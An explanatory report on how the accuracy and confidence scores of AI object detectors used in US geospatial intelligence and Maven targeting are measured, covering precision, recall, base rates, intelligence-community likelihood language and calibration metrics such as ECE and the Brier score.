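# Reliability, calibration and explanation of AI detections in geospatial intelligence

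## What a detection says and what an intelligence judgement needs

Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is intelligence drawn from imagery, maps and other data tied to a place. Computer-vision models now do part of the initial search for aircraft, vehicles, ships and buildings in satellite, aerial and drone imagery, which analysts once did by eye. The models produce detections, each consisting of a marked area of an image, the class of object predicted to be there and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Detections feed intelligence reports and, in some military systems, lists of possible targets. Anyone who relies on them needs to know how often they are wrong (reliability), how closely the scores match the actual rate of correct detections (calibration) and what each detection is based on (explanation).

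### Who produces GEOINT, and where the model comes in

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines geospatial intelligence broadly, as the exploitation and analysis of imagery and geospatial information to describe, assess and depict physical features and activities on or about the earth. The same section distinguishes imagery, which is a likeness of a feature or object together with its positional data, from imagery intelligence, which is produced by interpreting imagery and other material. A detection falls awkwardly between the two. It is more than a likeness because a model has already classified something, but nobody has yet weighed it against anything else.

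The main American producer of geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), an intelligence agency that is also part of the Pentagon. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, described its mission as targeting, warning and safety of navigation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, put its workforce at over 15,000, at more than 200 sites in 20 countries, in *National Security Space Programs*, his written testimony to Congress. He also reported that a single NGA web service delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to users in 2025. The agency expects the volume of GEOINT data to as much as triple within five to ten years, according to its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

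That volume explains the present order of work. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described it at a conference on 16 June 2026, in remarks that MeriTalk reported. When an image comes down, NGA first runs computer vision over it. Analysts use the results to help decide which images to look at, then work out what the objects in them mean. NGA puts the analysts' observations into a structured form and feeds them back into its AI systems, partly as labels for training the next model. If analysts skip an image because of the model's output, an object that the model missed there may never become a label, a weakness that Baker did not address.

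NGA Maven, the agency's computer-vision programme, produces millions of detections and has over 30,000 active users, according to Markham. Its detections also go to the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, where US commands combine them with other intelligence for planning and targeting. The NGA also buys detections from commercial firms. In *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, Taylor (2025) reported a contract under which the satellite company Maxar marks aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at sites around the world, within hours of taking the image. The contract is part of a purchasing programme named Luno. The agency's head of commercial operations said that 85 to 90 per cent of Luno contracts use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

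Some products now reach their readers with no analyst in between. NGA puts a border around these with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", as Whitworth explained in June 2025 in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label shows whether a machine exploited the image, disseminated the product, or both. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also conceded that in targeting and warning a human may need to double-check the model. The agency did not release the label's full text, but as Whitworth described it, the label identifies who did the work without indicating how often such work is wrong.

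### From pixels to boxes

The objects NGA looks for are tiny. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Whitworth compared the task with an airport face scanner, where the traveller stands still and the face fills about 80 per cent of the view. He said NGA's objects fill about two hundred-thousandths of one per cent, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. That is one part in five million, or about 320 pixels (a patch of about 18 by 18) in a scene 40,000 pixels on a side.

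A detector usually cannot process such a scene all at once, so software first cuts it into tiles, typically several hundred to about a thousand pixels on a side. Neighbouring tiles overlap so that a ship cut off at the edge of one appears complete in the next.

Each tile then goes through a neural network, a program with millions of numerical settings that engineers have tuned on labelled examples. For thousands of positions in the tile the network computes a candidate box. The box has a centre, a width and a height, and in many overhead models an angle too, because parked aircraft point in every direction. For each box the network also computes a raw number, *z*, for every class on its list, and a fixed function squeezes *z* into the range from 0 to 1. A common choice is the sigmoid:

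σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid function turns a *z* of 1.39 into a confidence score of 0.80. The formula doesn't guarantee that 80 out of 100 boxes with this score are correct. That depends on the model's training and on how closely the new images resemble the training images.

A detector can only assign the classes it was trained on. One trained on Maxar's four kinds of object has no output for "inflatable decoy" or "fairground ride", so it either leaves such an object unmarked or labels it as one of the four, sometimes with a high score.

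One aircraft usually sets off several overlapping boxes, both within a tile and where tiles overlap. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression. The software moves all boxes back into the coordinates of the full scene, keeps the one with the highest score, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the procedure with what remains. This works well on a half-empty apron. On a packed vehicle park it can delete a real neighbour along with the duplicates. (Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip the step.)

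Finally, the software discards detections that score below the operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst never sees a box scored 0.49. Someone chose that threshold, and an analyst who sees only the remaining boxes cannot tell from the screen what a different one would have shown.

### Counting right and wrong boxes

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn on the same images. The two never coincide exactly, so the testers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

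IoU = area of overlap / combined area of the two boxes

An aircraft's true box measures 40 by 40 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels, and the combined area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000. The IoU is therefore 0.60, which passes the common requirement of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.75. The same offset lowers the IoU more for small objects. A box that is 4 pixels off has an IoU of 0.82 on the aircraft but only 0.43 on a car measuring 10 by 10 pixels. Under the 0.5 requirement, the tester records a false alarm and a miss for the car, although any analyst would have found it.

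Once the matches are settled, two ratios describe the result. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that the model finds. Suppose ten aircraft stand on an airfield and the detector has eight boxes left after thresholding. Six match aircraft, and the other two enclose a fuel truck and a shadow.

Precision = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60

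With a lower threshold, the same model returns 14 boxes, nine of them correct. Recall rises to 0.90 and precision falls to 0.64. Neither ratio therefore means much without the threshold and the IoU rule, and a supplier who quotes only one ratio leaves out necessary information. A warning analyst worried about missing a bomber may accept the lower threshold, but five wrong boxes out of 14 are a more serious problem for someone drawing up a list of targets.

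### From a mark to a judgement

An intelligence judgement usually claims much more than a detection does, which is only that an object of some class lies inside a box. Suppose a detection is labelled "missile launcher", and the key line of a report is that force X has an operational launcher at the site. For that line to be true, there must be an object at the site, and it must be a launcher. It must belong to X rather than to a neighbouring force or an ally of X. It must be in operational use, since armies also keep launchers for training and parades. All of this must be true when somebody reads the report, rather than when the satellite passed over.

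The table gives illustrative probabilities for the first four steps. Each is conditional on the steps above it, so 0.80 is the probability that the vehicle belongs to X, given that there is a vehicle and it is a launcher.

| Step | Conditional probability | Running product | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object is there | 0.95 | 0.95 | The detector |
| It is a missile launcher | 0.90 | 0.86 | The detector, if the class is on its list |
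| It belongs to force X | 0.80 | 0.68 | Markings, location, other intelligence |
| It is in operational use | 0.95 | 0.65 | Activity at the site, earlier images |

The product, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, is about 0.65. Because the factors are conditional, multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. The fifth step, that nothing has changed since, depends on the age of the image and how easily the object moves. Its factor stays near 1 for years for a hangar, but may be 0.90 after a few hours for a wheeled launcher, which would lower the probability of the whole judgement to about 0.58.

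The detector reports only the first one or two rows. Many models merge these two into a single score, so a low score may reflect doubt about whether anything is there or about what it is. The later rows need evidence from outside the bounding box, and a higher score does not support them. The probability of the whole judgement is the product of the probabilities in the rows, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. If the third row is 0.80, the judgement is at most 0.80, even with a flawless detector.

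An analyst can revise the first set of numbers. Intercepted communications or a second image may raise the third factor, and if X is known to keep launchers at this site, the second factor should go up too. Much of analysis consists of making such revisions after the detection. Someone who reports the detector's 0.95 as the probability of the whole claim has skipped that work.

The steps a detector cannot perform matter most when the use of force is being considered. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth described the targeting task as telling combatants from non-combatants and enemy from non-enemy. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that NGA uses a "positive identification" to tell the commander how confident it is in that distinction. A model trained to find trucks can locate one, but establishing who is driving it and for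 what purpose belongs to the third and fourth rows of the table.

### How analysts must express uncertainty

The intelligence agencies have had their own rules for uncertainty since long before they had detectors. The current ones stand in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies to the whole US intelligence community. When an analyst states how likely something is, the directive prescribes the vocabulary:

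| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, the launcher judgement, at 0.65, is "likely". The detector's 0.95 for the first step is on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain". A reader told either of those instead of "likely" will plan differently.

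Analytic confidence is a separate rating, which ODNI bases on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Another standard requires them to identify the sources and methods behind a judgement and to describe what affects their quality. The directive's examples include accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception, the age of the information and technical elements of collection.

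The National Intelligence University, a school within the intelligence community, reviewed how agencies use these ratings in practice, with information up to April 2019 (NIU 2024). It found that the directive's 2007 version had left confidence levels undefined, that agencies then adopted differing criteria, and that the 2015 rule on separate sentences did not end the confusion. Part of the trouble is that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not independent. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty.

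In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that seven likelihood bands are too many and complains that analysts must work in steps of five percentage points. That complaint fits only the two ends of the scale; the band for "likely" is 25 points wide. The former analyst also recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny share used the framework. This is one person's memory, but it is a reason not to assume that every report follows the directive.

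### Why the score is neither likelihood nor confidence

Into this already muddled vocabulary comes a third number, and engineers have named it "confidence".

If a model is calibrated, a detection's score is the probability that a box with this label matches an object of this class. About 80 per cent of detections scored 0.8 are then correct, and likewise for every other score. The directive's likelihood terms apply to the event or development in the judgement, which in the example is X's operational launcher, and they are supposed to reflect all the relevant information rather than one tile of one image. Even with a calibrated model, then, a score of 0.92 does not mean that the judgement is 92 per cent likely to be true, and so "very likely". If the model is not calibrated, the score is the output of a function that squeezes raw values into a fixed range, not a probability, though it is still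 useful for ranking boxes from strong to weak.

A detector's confidence score also cannot stand in for analytic confidence. An analyst lowers confidence when there is only one source, when the image is a week old, or when the adversary is known to build decoys. An ordinary detector computes its score from the pixels of a tile, which do not contain those facts. A detection from a sensor and region that the training data covered well can score 0.92, and so can one from a desert absent from the training data, even though the evidence behind the second is much weaker.

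So a sentence such as "we have high confidence (0.92) that this is an operational launcher of force X" makes two errors. It treats a model's score as a rating of evidence, and it applies that score to inferences for which the model had no input. A version that follows the directive would read: "Force X probably has an operational launcher at the site. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because one recent image and one intercepted message support it and X has used decoys in the area." The detection is one of the sources for this second version, and the analyst should describe it to the reader.

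ODNI's directive does not mention machine learning, but it covers "methodologies" as well as sources, and a detector that helped to produce a judgement is surely a methodology. It is not obvious how analysts will handle information about a detector's uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) is a plan for interviews with analysts about large general-purpose AI models. It notes that earlier research leaves it unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty information these models give.

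### What an analyst would need from the model

To describe a detector honestly as a source, an analyst first needs to know its error rate, meaning its precision and recall at the threshold in use, on imagery like the imagery at hand. Public statements about the models of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) offer little of this information. Markham told Congress that automated tools do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work, and that commands report cutting the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year is how quickly the agency runs its models over incoming data. These statements concern volume and speed rather than accuracy. NGA claims on its web page that Maven has improved its models to meet or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but it gives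 no figures or test conditions and does not say which humans the models were compared with. The agency has begun a pilot scheme to accredit models, and better numbers may well be classified, but outside readers cannot tell whether they exist.

Second, the analyst needs scores that match how often detections are correct. If nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are correct, the analyst can use that number in the first rows of the chain. If only six in ten are correct, the launcher example starts from 0.6 instead, and care in the later steps can't make up for the difference.

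An error rate describes thousands of detections and a calibrated score describes a group of similar ones, but the analyst has to judge a single detection. An explanation could help if somebody can check it, whether it consists of highlighted pixels, similar examples from the training data, or a written reason. A heat map that highlights the launcher looks convincing, but it might look just as convincing if the model had responded to the earth bank around the vehicle. In that case, the model will also mark empty earth banks as launchers.

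## Measuring how often detections are right

Testers measure a detector's error rate by running it on a test set of labelled images kept out of its training. Precision and recall change with the confidence threshold, so researchers tend to combine results across all thresholds into one number, average precision. This number is useful for comparing models, but it isn't the error rate an analyst will see.

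### How average precision works

Take an airfield with four aircraft. The detector returns five boxes, and the tester sorts them by confidence score.

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Plotting the third column against the fourth gives the precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under it, which *MKSNet* (2025), a paper on small objects in remote sensing, writes as

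AP = ∫₀¹ P(*r*) d*r*

where P(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. In the example each aircraft found adds a quarter to recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth aircraft, which the detector never found, adds nothing.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average of AP over all classes. Many papers then average again over ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, a convention described in *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (2026). mAP@0.50 is the score at the most lenient requirement alone, and mAP@0.50:0.95 is the average over all ten.

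A deployed system runs at one threshold, but AP describes the whole list of detections. At a threshold of 0.8, the airfield detector shows two boxes, both correct, and misses half the aircraft. At 0.5, it shows four boxes, one of them wrong, and misses one aircraft. AP is 0.69 in both cases. AP also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.69, although a threshold of 0.5 would then remove every box.

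*On Detection Reliability for Small Object Segmentation* (2026) reports one small-object detector that had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.82, an mAP@0.50 of 0.90 and an mAP@0.50:0.95 of 0.53 on the same 71 objects. The recall shows that the detector missed 13 of them, which can't be worked out from either mAP. The second mAP is lower because it requires predicted boxes to match the true ones more closely. Accurate box placement matters for measuring a runway or aiming at something, but much less for deciding whether to look at an image.

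### What detectors reach on overhead imagery

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are public sets of labelled images. The best-known benchmark for overhead images is DOTA, whose first version has 2,806 images and 15 classes. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2026) claims the best result on that version, an mAP of 78.72 per cent, 0.33 points above the previous best.

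The same paper also reports results for its method on a set of ship images, using two common formulas for the area under the curve. With one detector, the method's gain was 1.23 points under the older formula and 0.43 under the newer one. Changing the formula can therefore shift a reported gain by more than the small margin between the leading models on DOTA.

The mean also hides how well a detector finds the objects that matter most to an intelligence user. Only five of DOTA's 15 classes are things that move: planes, helicopters, ships, small vehicles and large vehicles. The others include tennis courts, swimming pools and roundabouts, and each counts as much towards the mean as helicopters do. A missile launcher would presumably fall under "large vehicle", along with buses and lorries, so even the AP for that class is a poor guide to how well the detector finds launchers.

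Other benchmarks have finer classes. xView has over a million objects in 60 classes. According to *OBB-PBD* (2026), FAIR1M extends the DOTA line of benchmarks to fine-grained categories. RarePlanes divides aircraft into seven classes, four of them military, and is one of three datasets on which *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven detectors. The same boxes score worse when the classes are finer. Suppose a detector boxes 95 of 100 aircraft and classifies 70 of them correctly by type. Its recall is 0.95 on a test with the single class "plane" but 0.70 on a test by type, where the 25 misclassified aircraft count as false alarms as well as misses. Those 25 errors are a problem for an analyst counting bombers, but not for one who only wants to know whether the airfield is in use.

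Detectors that do well on ordinary photographs often do badly on aerial images. *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) compared two generations of a popular detector family on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and VisDrone, a set of drone images. On VisDrone, scores were much lower and the newer generation's advantage was smaller. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) found that no model exceeded 10 per cent AP, averaged over the IoU requirements, on small objects seen from the air. Over all viewpoints, one of the better models scored about 6 per cent on small objects and 53 per cent on large ones. Further training on VisDrone barely improved its score on small objects and cut its score on large ones by more than half. The study tested off-the-shelf models, so its results are better evidence of how ready-made detectors perform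 than of what a specialist team could build.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these scores treat the human labels as the truth, but those labels can miss many objects. Version 1.5 of DOTA uses the same images as version 1.0 but adds one class and labels for objects of 10 pixels or less. According to *FGAA-FPN* (2026), the number of labelled objects rose from 188,282 to 403,318. Under the old labels, a correct detection of one of the newly labelled tiny vehicles would have counted as a false alarm.

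In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard sets of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. On COCO, the most widely used set, their labels covered 40 per cent more objects than the originals, partly because they marked objects that the originals had lumped into groups. Missing boxes were the main fault, and wrong classes were rare. Most of the missing objects were small or doubtful. Of the 16,219 missing on COCO, only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and were objects on which the judges largely agreed. None of the four sets is overhead imagery, but a car in a satellite image is often far smaller than 40 pixels, so there is little reason to expect satellite images to be labelled better.

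Correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly not their ranking. If the same is true for overhead imagery, benchmark scores are poor estimates of how often a model is right, though they are still a decent way to compare two models.

The harm that label errors in training do to a detector depends on the type of error. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted the labels of an aerial data set. Missing or surplus labels lowered the detector's mAP by less than two points, even at a noise level of 60 per cent, whereas badly placed boxes nearly halved it at 30 per cent. When an object is only a few pixels wide, a slightly misplaced box covers very little of it.

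Labels on military data can also be unreliable. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System, first used volunteers from the armed services to label drone footage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that the volunteers were inconsistent and that some scrawled expletives on the images. She said that labelling problems persist, and that NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

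### Rare targets among many other vehicles

Precision also depends on the base rate, a larger problem that even perfect labels would not solve. Suppose a region contains 200,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a model finds 90 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everything else. The table compares this search with a test on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles.

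| | Balanced test | Search of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 |
| Other objects | 100 | 199,900 |
| Launchers found | 90 | 90 |
| Expected false detections | 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | over 99% | about 8% |

The model is identical in both columns. If *R* is recall, *F* the share of other objects that the model wrongly flags, and *b* the base rate, then

Precision = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *F*(1 − *b*))

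*F* has little effect on the share of detections that are correct when *b* is one half, but it largely determines that share when *b* is one in 2,000. In that case, *F* would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.045 per cent for half the detections in the region to be correct, and to 0.005 per cent, or one false alarm per 20,000 objects, for nine in ten to be correct. Raising the threshold lowers *F* but also misses more launchers.

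A precision of 8 per cent can still be useful for screening. The model has reduced 200,000 objects to about 1,090, which a team of analysts can check in a reasonable time, and 90 of the 100 launchers are among them. If the output were used as a list of targets, however, 11 out of 12 entries would be wrong.

Knowing where to look helps more than most improvements to the model. If all 100 launchers stood among 2,000 vehicles near known missile bases, searching only those areas would produce nine or ten false detections and a precision of about 90 per cent. A single precision figure for a detector is therefore close to meaningless without the place and the mix of objects behind it. AP has the same weakness because it is calculated from precision. DOTA's first version averages 67 labelled objects per image, whereas much of the earth's surface contains nothing on a detector's list, so any detection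 there is a false alarm. A buyer should ask for false alarms per square kilometre on ordinary terrain, alongside recall.

### How many test cases are enough

Rare targets are also hard to test on because there are so few of them. Suppose a model finds all 30 launchers in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is about 4 per cent for a miss rate of 10 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent.

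After *n* trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. A bound of 1 per cent therefore requires about 300 error-free trials. One error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Even a large benchmark can have too few test examples of a class to measure a detector's accuracy on it precisely. xView contains over a million objects, but the usual practice is to set aside a random tenth of its images for testing, so a class with 300 labelled examples has only about 30 in the test set. The small-object detector that found 58 of 71 objects had a measured recall of 82 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 71 to 89 per cent.

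The arithmetic also assumes independent trials. Three hundred pictures of the same ten launchers, parked at the same base in the same month, are closer to ten trials than to 300. Vehicles for testing false alarms are plentiful, but many more are needed. Showing that the model flags fewer than one in 20,000 vehicles that aren't launchers would require testing it on about 60,000 of them without a single false alarm, and somebody would have to confirm that none is a launcher.

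### Maven compared with soldiers

The only public comparison of Maven's accuracy with that of people comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg report, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, and later accounts describe it differently. According to Nordot, soldiers using various types of imaging data correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60 per cent and falls to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures, but for "objects" rather than tanks, and identifies the people as analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times also writes "objects" and attributes the figures to Pentagon data.

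The version about tanks is the most specific, but it doesn't define "correctly identify". The 60 per cent could be recall, meaning Maven missed four tanks in ten, or precision, meaning four in ten of the things it called tanks were something else. It could also be the share of vehicles that Maven named correctly after someone had pointed them out, which wouldn't measure how well it finds them. None of the three accounts gives a threshold, a false-alarm rate or the number of tanks. Without the number of tanks, it's hard to tell how large the gap between Maven and the soldiers really is. If Maven was tested on 50 tanks and the soldiers on a separate set of 50, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 points.

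Developers have also retrained the models since the comparison, so it does not show whether Maven performs better or worse in 2026.

Earlier figures are no easier to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim of about 80 per cent accuracy a week into the first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. These figures could both be right if they covered different objects or defined accuracy differently. Manson told The Wire China that the project's testers struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline. The testers also argued that comparing algorithms with people was unfair, because algorithms can cover far more ground and leave the checking to people. That is a reasonable defence of using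 the tool for search, but because people then have to check the detections, the false-alarm rate is the figure to publish.

The 18th Airborne Corps tests its system every 90 days, Brigadier General John Cogbill explained in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Staff watch as the system marks a tank and the analyst agrees, then compare the results with a baseline from 2020. Cogbill graded the system a "C" but gave no rates. As he described it, the check starts from the system's own marks, so it can measure precision but would miss any tank the system didn't mark. Measuring recall needs a separate search of the same images. The analyst also sees the system's answer before giving their own. Penquitt and colleagues found that seeing a proposed label made people more likely to confirm it on some data sets but had hardly any effect on others.

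No later official accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public, only more figures on speed and staffing. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that one targeting cell had cut the time its work took from hours to minutes in an exercise. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed explainer from 2026, credits the system with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces could strike in a day but gives no error rate. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) found no evidence for the claim that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

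NGA does set numerical targets for software that extracts map features such as roads and buildings. It wants at least 90 per cent accuracy, and 99 per cent for some uses, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. These are requirements for a product it has yet to buy. For a common feature such as a road, 99 per cent accuracy may be enough. But with the 100 launchers among 200,000 objects, a model that marked nothing would be 99.95 per cent accurate while missing every launcher.

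## Measuring whether confidence scores mean what they say

An analyst who sees a score of 0.92 beside a box wants to know how often boxes with that score are correct. AP does not measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Testers have to measure it separately, but they can use the same labelled images and matching rule as for precision and recall.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

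A model is calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*

The left side is the share of detections with score *s* that are correct under the chosen IoU rule. Each box is either right or wrong, so only a group of detections can be calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions scored 0.7. If seven are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on that data, although each score differs from the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7. The review covers 82 metrics, which suggests that researchers haven't agreed on one.

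Scores rarely repeat exactly, so testers sort detections into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. They then draw a reliability diagram, which plots the share of correct detections in each bin against the bin's mean score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Lane advises placing each point at the bin's mean score rather than its midpoint, because scores between 0.9 and 1.0 may cluster around 0.91 or 0.99. The diagram should also show the number of detections in each bin, since a point based on only eight detections may be off the diagonal by chance.

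### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and result, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |share correct in bin *b* − mean score in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of detections in bin *b* and *N* the total. Suppose a test yields 1,000 detections in three bins.

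| Detections | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 150 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.033 |

The ECE is 0.07, an average error of seven percentage points across all bins. The error is larger in the top bin, which a targeting decision would use rather than boxes scored 0.30. The scores in that bin imply that 12 of its 150 boxes are wrong, but 45 were wrong in the test.

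Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.22. Lane thinks it may suit safety-critical uses best, but warns that with a small test set it depends heavily on where the tester puts the bin edges. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap here, because with 105 of 150 boxes correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share correct runs from about 0.62 to 0.77. With 14 of 20 correct, it would run from 0.48 to 0.85. A targeting cell would learn most from the gap among detections above its own operating threshold, reported with such an interval.

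Small samples also inflate the ECE. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. In a perfectly calibrated bin where half the detections are correct, the average measured gap is about 0.12 with ten detections and about 0.013 with 1,000. As Lane notes, the same model therefore tends to get a lower ECE on a larger test set. A buyer can't fairly compare two suppliers' figures without knowing the size of each test.

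One remedy is to give every bin the same number of detections. Lane reports that this reduces the bias but makes bins wide where scores are sparse. In the example, four such bins would group the 150 top-scoring detections with 100 of those scored 0.60. The gap in that bin would be 0.17, which understates the worst error.

The ECE is also insensitive to errors in very low scores. If boxes scored 0.001 are correct one time in a hundred, the scores are wrong by a factor of ten, yet the gap between score and accuracy is only 0.009. This matters in a search for rare objects, where analysts may set a low threshold.

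### Why a calibrated model can still be useless

Of the 1,000 detections in the example, 398 are correct. If the developer replaced every score with 0.398, the ECE would fall to zero, but the model would be useless for sorting detections. They would all have the same score, so any threshold would keep all of them or none.

The Brier score, which meteorologists developed to grade weather forecasts, penalises this. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

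Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*s_i* − *y_i*)²

where *y_i* is 1 if detection *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If every detection has its bin's mean score, the original detector gets 0.225 and the constant one 0.240. By this measure the original is better, whereas the ECE favours the useless one.

The Brier score splits into parts that explain the difference:

Brier = calibration loss − resolution + uncertainty

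Calibration loss is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.010 in the example. Resolution is the extent to which the bins' results differ from the overall result of 0.398. It comes to 0.025, and it is a benefit, hence the minus sign. Uncertainty is 0.398 × 0.602, or 0.240, and depends only on how many of the detections are correct. The constant model has no calibration loss and no resolution, so it is left with the 0.240. (Forecasters call the calibration loss "reliability", a much narrower meaning than consistent performance in use.)

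Lane cautions that splitting the Brier score into calibration loss, resolution and uncertainty is informative only when many detections share a score. If every score is unique, resolution and uncertainty cancel out and the calibration loss equals the whole Brier score. Testers therefore have to group the scores first and accept a small discrepancy.

A more practical problem is that the uncertainty term changes with the data. In the earlier search for launchers, 8 per cent of detections were correct. A model that scored every box 0.08 would get a Brier score of about 0.07 there, which looks far better than 0.225 even though such a model cannot separate correct detections from false ones. Brier scores are comparable only on the same set of detections, and two detectors run on the same images rarely return the same set.

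### From classifiers to detectors

Statisticians and engineers developed most of these measures for classifiers, which assign one label to each input. A detector also decides how many boxes to return and where to put them. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted the ECE to this task as the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE):

D-ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |precision in bin *b* − mean score in bin *b*|

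D-ECE differs from ECE only in using precision instead of the classifier's accuracy, so the 0.07 in the three-bin example is already a D-ECE. Like precision, D-ECE depends on the IoU requirement and the operating threshold.

D-ECE can group boxes by position and size as well as by score. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to 100 large and 100 small vehicle boxes. If 95 of the large boxes and 65 of the small ones are correct, 80% are correct overall, which matches the score, so the plain D-ECE is zero. With separate bins for the two sizes, the gap between the score and the share correct is 0.15 in each. An analyst looking only for small vehicles would be relying on scores that are 0.15 too high.

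Finer sorting needs far more data. The fullest version in the 2020 paper used five bins each for the score and the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. That makes 3,125 cells, so a test with 10,000 detections would average about three per cell. For satellite images, position within the frame is probably the least useful of these, since it mostly reflects where the software cut the tile. Size is worth keeping. *Beyond Classification* (2023) measured calibration separately by object size and found that two common detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, had similar calibration errors on small objects. On medium-sized ones, FCOS was better calibrated, although both had the same AP.

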